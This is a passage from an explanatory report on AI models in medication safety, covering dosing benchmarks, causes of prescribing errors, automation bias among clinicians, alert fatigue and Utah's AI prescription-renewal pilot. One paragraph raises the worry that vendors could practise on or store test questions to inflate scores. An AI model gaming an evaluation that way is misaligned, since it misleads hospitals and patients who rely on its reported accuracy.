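*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people used the product labels to mark the correct answer to each question as "yes", "no" or "not enough information", and agreed on 222 of them. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer was scored. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, got 62.2% of the questions right, compared with 49.6% for answering "no" to every question.

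How often a model approved a dose that the label prohibits matters more for safety. Across models, this ranged from 14.0% to 60.5% of the 114 questions with a prohibited dose. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The daily total of 4,000 mg is within the general maximum, but each dose is twice the limit for a single dose.

These results overstate how dangerous the models are in some respects. Refusing a permitted dose counts as an error but rarely hurts anyone. The labels are also strict. Extra Strength Tylenol, a paracetamol brand, has a daily limit of 3,000 mg, so approving 3,500 mg would count as an error even though it is below the general maximum.

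*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task of hospital prescribing, using 1,547 questions built from the records of 584 patients. A model receives the patient's history, allergies, test results and treatment so far, then chooses the next medicines from a list that includes doses and routes. The correct answers are the medicines the hospital's doctors ordered, and the wrong options are ones that would suit a slightly different patient.

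Of the 16 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score. On average, it chose 85% of the right medicines, but about 24% of its choices were wrong. GPT-5 got the whole list exactly right more often than any other model, in 48.7% of questions. It did so in 69.2% of questions with one right medicine, but in only 6.0% of those with seven or more.

In June 2026, *Don't stop the heart* reported that GPT-5-Chat averaged 45% accuracy on questions about potassium, which can stop the heart if the dose is too high. The model expressed high confidence in every answer, so a doctor could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

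In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) assessed whole treatment plans, not only doses. They took 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and physicians made ten variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as starting an antibiotic or ordering a test, by how much good or harm each would do. An updated version of the study covers 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical search tools. In that version, following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

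More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed. Omissions made up 76.6% of all harmful errors, according to Fortune (2026). When a plan is sensible except for one missing medicine, a doctor sees nothing wrong on the screen, as with the thyroid reminder that stopped appearing at the Brigham.

### Where the errors come from

Many clinical tools use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and the model writes an answer from the best matches. The search can return a study of the wrong kind of patient, or a guideline that a newer one has replaced. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review, notes that models failed on guidelines published after their training ended. Retrieval can solve this problem, but only if someone keeps the collection up to date. If an old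 dosing guideline stays in the collection, the model may repeat the old dose whenever the search returns that guideline, and each answer will cite a real document.

AI models can still get a dose wrong when they are given the right document. When the researchers gave GPT-5-Chat the potassium guideline, its accuracy rose only to 65%. Kousar and colleagues gave eight models a sheet of facts from the product labels. All eight became more accurate, but six became worse at recognising when a question lacked essential information, such as the time of the last dose. The sheet may have made those questions look easier to answer than they were.

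Units are another source of error. Stanford (2025) gives the example of a person typing milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold difference. A model can copy such a mistake from the record or make a new one. Suppose a child's weight of 15 kg is recorded as 33 pounds, and the software passes only the number 33 to the model. At 15 mg per kilogram, the right dose of paracetamol is 225 mg, but the model treats 33 as kilograms and calculates 495 mg. If the software always drops the unit, the same error can affect every child whose weight is recorded in pounds.

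A model may fail to account for an allergy or a kidney result because it never received that information. The record of a long hospital stay can be longer than a model can take in, so someone has to decide what to cut. Chen and colleagues removed the oldest events but kept the patient's background, including allergies. A hospital system that simply cut off the beginning of the record could remove the allergies too, and the model would then give advice suited to a patient without allergies.

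The model may also fail to use information it receives. In RxEval, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, 85.4% of the allergy errors disappeared. The model evidently had the medical knowledge it needed, but the position of the allergy list in the prompt affected whether it applied that knowledge.

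AI models can fail to infer from a test result that a patient's kidney problems make a medicine risky. GPT-5.4 was given a patient's creatinine level of 2.3 mg/dL, which suggests poor kidney function, but still chose intravenous magnesium. The kidneys remove magnesium, so it could have built up in the patient's blood. Software that first calculated kidney function and stated the result in words might prevent some of these errors.

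Models can also invent facts. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* tested models on China's pharmacist licensing exam, and several made up drug names, doses or side effects on obscure questions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* describes a study of discharge summaries written by AI, in which 6% of the summaries contained invented information and 3% added medicines that nobody had prescribed. The models in that review are now old, so the percentages may no longer apply. But an invented medicine in a discharge summary is particularly troublesome because the patient's next doctor may continue it.

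A model may do worse with kinds of patients that are rare in its training data. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* tested five models on faulty prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models were good at detecting wrong dosage forms and routes of administration but missed many errors in prescriptions for children and cancer patients. Kimi, a Chinese model, found the most errors, and the Chinese models as a group did better than ChatGPT. Training data may explain that difference, but the study did not establish the cause.

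Overall accuracy can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose a model is right on 98% of orders for adults and 70% of orders for children, and children account for 2% of a hospital's orders. Its overall accuracy is 97.4%. If the hospital opens a children's ward and their share rises to 20%, overall accuracy falls to 92.4%, even though the model is unchanged and its error rate for children is still 30%.

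### When the model changes overnight

When an AI model runs on a company's servers, the company can replace the version behind a product without changing what users see on the screen. A hospital may not know about such a change, although it usually knows when it installs new software itself. Kousar and colleagues' results show how much behaviour can differ between versions and between sets of instructions, though they did not study updates.

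| Model and instructions | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini with a checklist** | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini with label facts** | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| **GPT-5.6-terra** | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

A company that switched from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.6-terra would get fewer dangerous approvals. It would also get more complaints, because the newer model approved only 51.4% of permitted doses, down from 77.0%. A short checklist reminding the model to check the strength, the timing, the 24-hour total and any missing information had an even larger effect. With it, the model approved no prohibited doses, but it was right less often than if it had answered "yes" every time.

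A vendor can add such a reminder without changing the model, so someone reading a log that records only the model's version could not tell why its behaviour changed. The effect is also hard to predict. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete answers improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical search tools worse.

A stable score after an update can also be misleading. In RxEval, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same overall, 71.8 and 71.9 out of 100. If an update corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, the total stays the same, but different patients are at risk. A hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases and compare the old and new versions case by case, which will reveal, for example, whether the 50 spoiled answers all concern patients with kidney failure.

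### Widespread but hard to reproduce

A language model's mistakes can depend on small details of the question, which makes them harder to reproduce than a fixed rule's. Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that should not have affected the treatment, and every model performed worse.

When the wording of a question stays the same, though, models tend to repeat their errors. In the tests on paracetamol and ibuprofen, the models gave their most common answer in 80.5% to 93.6% of runs, far more often than they were right. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, but its most common answer was correct for only 54.8% of questions. Asking a model the same question again is therefore a poor way to check its answer.

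These two findings mean that anyone investigating a complaint needs the exact wording of the original prompt. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose for 2% of the ways doctors phrase a question. If doctors ask the question 100,000 times, about 2,000 of the answers will be wrong. But an investigator who tries 20 phrasings at random has a 67% chance of seeing only correct answers, and may conclude that the doctor misread the screen.

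How a hospital uses a model affects how systematic its errors are. When doctors type their own questions into a chatbot, their wording differs, so the mistakes vary. A "suggest a dose" button might send the same instructions and the same fields from the record every time. Two patients with the same infection and similar kidney results would then produce nearly identical prompts, and probably the same mistake. Building a model into the record system can therefore make its errors easier to reproduce, but also more likely to affect every similar patient.

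### Using one model to check another

If different models make unrelated mistakes, a second model is an inexpensive and effective check. Wu and colleagues found that letting several AI models work together improved the results of general-purpose models. This is some evidence that the models' mistakes differ, since the improvement would be unlikely if they all made exactly the same errors.

But the models also share weaknesses. In the same study, most of the severe errors across the models were omissions, and irrelevant details lowered every model's performance. A second model may well fail to detect that the first has left out a medicine if it would have left it out too.

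How well one model can check another depends heavily on how much their errors overlap. Of the 114 prohibited doses, GPT-5.4-mini approved 26 and GPT-5.6-terra approved 17. If their errors were unrelated, they would both approve about four of the same doses. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, GPT-5.4-mini would approve all 17 doses that GPT-5.6-terra approved, so using it as a check would catch none of them. The models' overall scores would be the same in either case, so a hospital has to compare their answers to each question. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share much of their training.

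Models from different companies can make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. For example, two models that receive the same outdated guideline may both recommend the old dose. A test's answer key can also contain a model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues used models from the GPT-5 series to write and check the wrong options in the RxEval test. A physician reviewed 95 of these options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate, but the review covered only 19 prescribing decisions, so some of the models' errors could remain.

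A model that reviews a doctor's plan may not be independent of the doctor either. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-4o scored 57% on 61 cases when it worked alone and 92% with an expert's input. A clinician's input can also push a model towards harmful advice. Primed double-checking by nurses has the same weakness. A model will be a more useful check if it makes its own recommendation before it sees the doctor's.

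Asking a colleague for a second opinion may not help as much as it used to. Timothy Aungst, a professor of pharmacy practice, points out in Drug Topics' *FAQ* (2026) that a pharmacist may not realise a colleague's answer came from an AI tool. If both have used the same tool, the colleague's answer is not an independent check.

A fixed dose limit does not depend on how a model interprets text. Kousar and colleagues tried a simple rule-based program on their 230 questions, but it could process only 38 and got 13 of those right. It struggled mainly with everyday language. Hospital software usually stores the drug, dose and weight in separate fields, so a rule can compare them directly. Such a rule is probably a better safeguard against a tenfold overdose than a second language model, but it can't detect a medicine missing from the plan.

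### The errors that models could prevent

People make many medication errors too, and models can help to find them. According to Stanford, prescription errors cause at least 1.5 million preventable adverse events a year in the United States. Westbrook and colleagues found that hospital staff miss most prescribing errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites an earlier trial in which a language model and a physician together found significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

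NOHARM also provides evidence in favour of the models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI system. Physicians are a better comparison, because they normally intervene. In the study's trial with 101 physicians, they wrote better treatment plans when they had access to GPT-5.4 but still scored below the leading models working alone. However, the physicians and models worked from written cases, whereas a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask about what is missing from the record.

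A model could reduce the number of medication errors that reach patients even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose clinicians make errors in 0.5% of a million orders and later checks catch half of them, so that 2,500 reach patients. If a model makes errors in only 0.2% of orders, but the checks catch just a quarter of them because they look more convincing, 1,500 reach patients, which is 1,000 fewer.

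Whether this is an improvement for everyone depends on which patients the 1,500 errors affect. If the errors are spread evenly, each order has a lower risk. If they all fall among 10,000 orders for patients with kidney failure, 15% of those orders are wrong, compared with 0.25% when clinicians' errors were spread evenly. These patients would face a serious new danger even though the hospital had fewer errors overall.

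### What a fair comparison would measure

Aungst notes that most studies compare AI tools with answers people gave earlier or with question banks, and that few use real cases. Some compare models with people directly, such as *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025), which gave three models and 101 nurses the same nine questions about children's doses. But doing calculations on a questionnaire doesn't involve the interruptions of a night shift or a pharmacist who might catch a nurse's mistake.

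A fair comparison would follow similar real orders through ordinary care, with and without the model. Clinicians working without it should still have their usual references, alerts and pharmacists. The main result should be the number of errors that reach patients after these checks, with a separate count of those that cause harm. Researchers would also need to look for medicines that patients should have received but didn't, and report results separately for groups such as children and people with kidney disease. False alarms and delays matter too, because a model that flags every order would take up a lot of pharmacists' time even though it caught many errors.

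The people judging the answers should not know who or what produced them. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, 2026), two oral surgeons graded 108 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without knowing which model wrote each one. Researchers should also test the product that clinicians use. When Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into clinical AI products by hand, the results were worse than those from automated tests wherever both were available. They ran the two sets of tests at different times, so updates may explain some of the difference.

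Companies should not be able to practise on the test questions. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, raised a similar objection when he disputed Doximity's NOHARM score, telling Fortune that a rigorous study would not let an AI with a perfect memory ask for a re-test. Wu and colleagues had kept some cases private, and they found no model that did suspiciously well on the public ones. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the public cases, but a company that stores the questions sent to its product could also keep the private ones, so a second test needs new cases.

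## Do doctors and pharmacists catch the machine's errors?

When an AI model gives advice about a medicine, a doctor or pharmacist usually has to accept it before it affects a patient. How well this protects patients depends on how often that person notices wrong advice. Some studies that seem to support human review instead measure how well people find a colleague's mistakes with a machine's help. Success at that task is not evidence that people will catch the machine's own mistakes, because in those cases its advice misleads them.

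### Finding a colleague's mistake

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested the first task in Singapore, using 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors adapted from real errors in hospital records. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with advice from the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They correctly identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, they identified 66% with the model, about 1.5 times their accuracy alone.

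These gains are uncertain. With only six pharmacists, the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant. The errors also came from records of mistakes that someone had already noticed, so the test may have left out the ones that are hardest to catch.

The pharmacists did worse with the model on wrong doses, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that the model's training was not restricted to up-to-date dosing guidelines. A pharmacist who would have questioned a dose may have accepted it because the model did not flag it. The drop could also be due to chance, but it is a reason to test the second task separately.

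### When a warning fails to appear

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) were the first to test for it in prescribing software, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for them.

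The software simulated ordinary prescribing warnings and used no AI. For three patients it gave no warnings, and the students knew this. For another three it warned about the dangerous medicine. For the last three it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one.

With no warnings, the students missed 49% of the dangerous medicines, compared with 8% when the warnings were correct and 78% when the warning failed to appear. They also left out 64% of the safe medicines that had a false warning. The researchers had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software.

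This experiment is the most direct evidence on what happens when a safety alert breaks, as the amiodarone reminder did at the Brigham. But the students had little experience, and the false warning may have distracted them or convinced them that the software was working, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a missing alert.

The same figures show why a hospital would still want the warnings. If the software catches a share *p* of dangerous orders, the students would miss 0.08*p* + 0.78(1 − *p*) of them. This is less than the 49% they miss without the software if *p* is above about 41%. If the software catches 95%, they would miss about 12%. But a broken rule usually affects particular patients, such as everyone taking one drug. For those patients, the share of errors that students miss rises from 49% to 78%, however well the software works for everyone else.

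### Wrong advice from AI

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

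Doctors and pharmacists may miss some of the machine's errors because they find it hard to ignore advice from any source, and AI gives them much more of it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

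AI errors can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six answers. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free answers, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

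That average includes the three cases without errors. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on someone who reads the advice could be larger. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

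In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of wrong advice and no advice on both diagnosis and treatment. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat fictionalised versions of real hospital patients with severe breathing problems. The clinicians decided whether each patient needed antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. A machine-learning model estimated how likely the patient was to have each of the three conditions these medicines treat.

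When the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its estimate made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Those who saw the estimate chose more unnecessary treatments and withheld more necessary ones. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. This was an online survey with no real patients at risk, so clinicians may take more care in a hospital, but they also have less time and more interruptions there.

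### Pills and discharge summaries

Two studies tested checks closer to the everyday handling of medicines. In the first, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures of the right pill. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. The model is normally right more than 98% of the time, but the researchers chose pictures that reduced this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough of its errors.

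Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong pills. Half of the pharmacists then used a plain version of the AI, and half used a version that also showed the model's level of certainty. When the AI flagged a wrong pill, they rejected 91.8% with the plain version and 96.1% with the version that showed certainty. When the AI approved a wrong pill, they rejected 76.7% and 83.3%, respectively.

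Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected against bad approvals, but the evidence is very thin. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong pills that the AI had approved, which gives 30 decisions for each version. The percentages correspond to 23 and 25 rejections. The figure for pharmacists working alone isn't an exact comparison either, because they checked different medicines when working without AI, according to a companion study, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*.

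The evidence on false objections is better, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. The pharmacists accepted 94.6% of the right pills when they worked alone, but only 81.2% of those the AI had objected to when they used the plain version. Rejecting a right pill wastes time and may delay a medicine, but the patient does not receive the wrong one. Overall, the AI still helped pharmacists catch wrong pills. It correctly objected to 22 of the 24 in the test, so pharmacists using the plain version rejected about 91% of the wrong pills, compared with 81% when they worked alone.

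The second study, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), examined mistakes that an AI model made during real work. In a trial at a children's emergency department, doctors prepared discharge documents either from a standard template or by reviewing an LLM's draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with LLM drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements that the child's record did not support, but they corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

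Misreading an abbreviation can easily change the medicine. "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and either looks natural in a finished sentence. In this trial, the reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the doctors' final records. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, but the difference between the two kinds of error is large.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 16 wrong abbreviations remained after their review. The number of edited drafts could therefore mislead a manager about how thorough the review was. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to compare the final documents with the original records.

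| Reviewers | Source of the advice | Errors in the advice | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **120 medical students** | Simulated prescribing warnings | Missing warning in 3 of 9 cases | Caught 22% of dangerous medicines | 51% without warnings |
| **27 radiologists** | Suggestions presented as AI | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience | 80% to 82% with correct suggestions |
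| **44 physicians** | LLM | 3 of 6 cases for half of the physicians | Scored 73% across all six cases | 85% with error-free LLM advice |
| **259 clinicians** | Learned model | At least one wrong estimate in 3 of 6 cases | 50% of treatment decisions correct | 62% without AI |
| **30 pharmacists** | Learned model | 2 wrong pills approved and 16 right pills rejected per 100 | Caught 77% or 83% of the wrong approvals | Rejected 81% of wrong pills without AI |
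| **Emergency doctors** | LLM | 44 errors of two kinds in 58 drafts, none planted | Corrected 24 of 44 | No comparable detection rate |

The comparison groups differ too much for the rows to show which profession is best at catching errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

There is only limited evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Lyell and colleagues interrupted their students during some cases and gave them longer lists of medicines in others, and neither made automation bias worse. Giving reviewers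 more time is therefore unlikely to be enough, although experiments of this kind do not reproduce conditions at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can reject an invented symptom from memory, but to check an abbreviation they have to find the original note and read the words around it. An LLM's fluent writing may make a doctor less likely to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

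Errors are also much rarer in practice than in experiments. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,200 prescriptions a week, 1% of the bottles contain the wrong pill, and an AI model approves one in twelve of these, as in the pharmacists' trial. The pharmacist will see one wrong approval a week, in about 1,200 checks, compared with one in every 50 checks in the trial. With a more accurate model, wrong approvals would be rarer still. People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. The radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a hospital's staff may see thousands. Detection rates in routine work could therefore be lower than in the table.

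A reviewer may also miss an error because they are looking at the same information as the machine. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) found that 93% of a pill-recognition model's mistakes involved confusing two pills of the same colour and shape. A person comparing photographs is most likely to confuse these pills too. The manufacturer's bottle would be a better check, because its label does not depend on the photograph. Similarly, a doctor who checks a dose against an AI summary of the record cannot see a kidney result that the summary left out.

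Reviewers with access to other information can still miss an error if they don't use that information or have already accepted the machine's answer. The clinicians in the treatment study could see each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, but wrong estimates still misled them.

### Why doctors override so many warnings

Reviewers who see too many false or unimportant warnings can start to overlook important ones too, which is called alert fatigue. Hospitals often use override rates, which measure how often clinicians proceed despite a warning, as a sign of alert fatigue.

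Clinicians override medication warnings at very high rates. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 warnings in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98%. Pharmacists saw more of these warnings than any other group. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug interaction warnings of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

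The override rate depends heavily on how researchers count overrides. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, 2020) found that emergency doctors at a hospital in Seoul had overridden 63.8% of 102,887 warnings. Park, Chae and colleagues (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, 2022) read patients' records at the same hospital and found a rate of 92.9% in a sample of 382 warnings. Many doctors who had seemed to accept a warning had ordered the same medicine again within 48 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the hospital had also changed its drug database and the later sample came from 20 medicines whose warnings doctors often overrode.

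A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then reviewed the warnings in the sample and judged only 28 of the 382 to be right for the patient. They considered 340 of the 355 overrides justified, and the doctors' responses appropriate in 92.4% of all cases. The panel members often disagreed before discussing a case, so the 92.4% figure is less exact than it looks, but most of the warnings were clearly of little use.

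The doctors nevertheless overrode 15 of the 28 valid warnings. A hospital could not detect this from the override rate alone. The actual rate was 92.9%, and doctors who overrode all 354 inappropriate warnings and accepted all 28 valid ones would have had almost the same rate, 92.7%.

Doctors may also know something that the software does not take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings that a patient's genes could make drugs such as ibuprofen riskier. Doctors overrode 37% of these warnings, far fewer than with most general warnings. The study's counts imply that they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which is reasonable evidence against an immediate reaction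 but weaker evidence against bleeding after months of use.

Hospitals can reduce the number of warnings or rank them by danger. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 warnings per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign removed three-quarters of the warnings, and clinicians accepted the system more readily. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. These figures measure only compliance, and a mandatory alert with a wrong threshold would block good prescriptions just as effectively. When reducing warnings, staff can also easily remove one that patients need.

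### The errors people do catch

Human review stops many errors. The pharmacists caught at least three-quarters of the wrong pills that the AI approved, and the emergency doctors removed four-fifths of the unsupported statements in their drafts. The doctors in Seoul also prevented errors through justified overrides. If they had obeyed every warning, they would have changed hundreds of suitable prescriptions.

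People are best at catching errors that are visible and contradict something they already know. A doctor who examined a child an hour ago will notice if the machine reports a symptom the child never had. A pharmacist can see that a round white tablet should have been a yellow capsule, and an emergency doctor knows why a very sick patient needs more than the usual dose.

Doctors and pharmacists are much worse at noticing a missing warning, a plausible but wrong word or an omitted treatment than at noticing an invented fact. This is a problem because omissions make up most of the severe errors of current AI models. Conscientious reviewers at a hospital could therefore catch most of the invented facts but few of the missing medicines.

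### Which remedies work?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. This suggests that a hospital can reduce this bias by changing how people review AI advice.

A pharmacist who calculates a dose before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when they reached their own conclusion before seeing advice. Veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's reading from the start, because those who decided first rarely changed their minds, even when the AI was right.

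People who decide before seeing the AI's advice can still abandon a good answer. The pathology experts always made their own estimate first, but they switched to the AI's side of a treatment-relevant threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. The main advantage of deciding first may be that, if the software saves both answers, a hospital can count how often the advice makes a decision better or worse.

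In one variation, the AI gives advice only when it disagrees with the pharmacist's decision. This takes less of the pharmacist's attention, but it gives no protection when both have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested it with 50 pharmacists and found that they lost more trust in the AI when it wrongly disagreed with them than when it made the same error in advice shown from the start. The study measured trust, not the number of errors caught, so it can't show which approach is safer.

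**Showing the source data.** At NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, junior doctors edited a smaller share of discharge summaries when AI had written the draft, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in those summaries. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that the hospital then linked every fact in an AI summary to its source. These links should make a wrong abbreviation much quicker to check, but they can't reveal a medicine the summary omitted, because there is no sentence to click on.

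A model's explanation differs from a source because the model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Showing which tools a model used may help more. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians were more accurate at judging a model that showed its tool use than one that showed only its reasoning. They still trusted 23.9% of the incorrect outputs from the model that showed its tool use.

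**Displaying uncertainty.** The pharmacists' trial is too small to show whether displaying uncertainty helps people catch wrong approvals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each answer, with the scores produced by three LLMs from different families. The physicians who saw these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

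This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, though the true benefit could be quite small. The trial tested the aids together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The traffic light was a second opinion from other models, so it could be green for a wrong answer if they made the same mistake as the first model.

**Withholding doubtful advice.** Jabbour and colleagues also tested a version of their AI that hid its wrong estimates and instead displayed a message deferring to the clinician. Treatment accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when clinicians saw the wrong advice and 62% when they worked without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI.

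All the clinicians in this group had ticked a box confirming that the message was not an opinion about the patient. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, much as the students took a missing warning as a sign of safety. The effect occurred mainly among clinicians who had not used such tools before, so practice may help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide.

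**Planting known errors.** A hospital can add fictitious orders with deliberate errors to its pharmacists' ordinary work and count how many they catch. Most of the experiments above used this method outside the workplace. It measures detection directly, unlike override rates and edit counts, and pharmacists also see errors more often. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when, and the software has to stop a test order before anyone prepares the medicine.

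The share of planted errors that doctors catch depends largely on which errors the hospital plants. At the detection rates from the emergency department, a hospital would conclude that its doctors catch 82% of AI errors if it planted only unsupported statements, but 27% if it planted only wrong abbreviations. The planted errors therefore need to resemble those the hospital's AI makes, including missing medicines.

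**Independent double checks.** If one pharmacist misses 23% of the wrong pills that the AI has approved, a second pharmacist whose misses were unrelated to the first's would reduce that to about 5%. As with nurses' double checks, the benefit is smaller if the second pharmacist relies on the same photograph or knows what the AI and the first pharmacist decided. Checking everything twice roughly doubles the staff time, so a hospital would probably have to reserve second checks for medicines such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy, where a single missed error can kill.

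## How many AI decisions must people review to find a fault?

An AI system saves little time if a person has to check everything it does. People can instead review every decision at first and only a sample later. That is safe only if the early reviews would have revealed a serious fault, which depends on how many decisions people review, how many errors they notice and which patients the errors affect. Utah began testing this kind of staged release in 2026 with AI systems that renew prescriptions.

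### Utah's two pilots

Doctronic runs the broader pilot. The company offers medical advice from a chatbot and video visits with doctors. A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It combines generative AI with fixed rules that pass some cases to a doctor. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

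Utah normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but the state can waive such rules for a limited test. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, required a physician to review every renewal in the test's first phase before it went to a pharmacy. Fortune (2026) had reported at the launch that no doctor was required.

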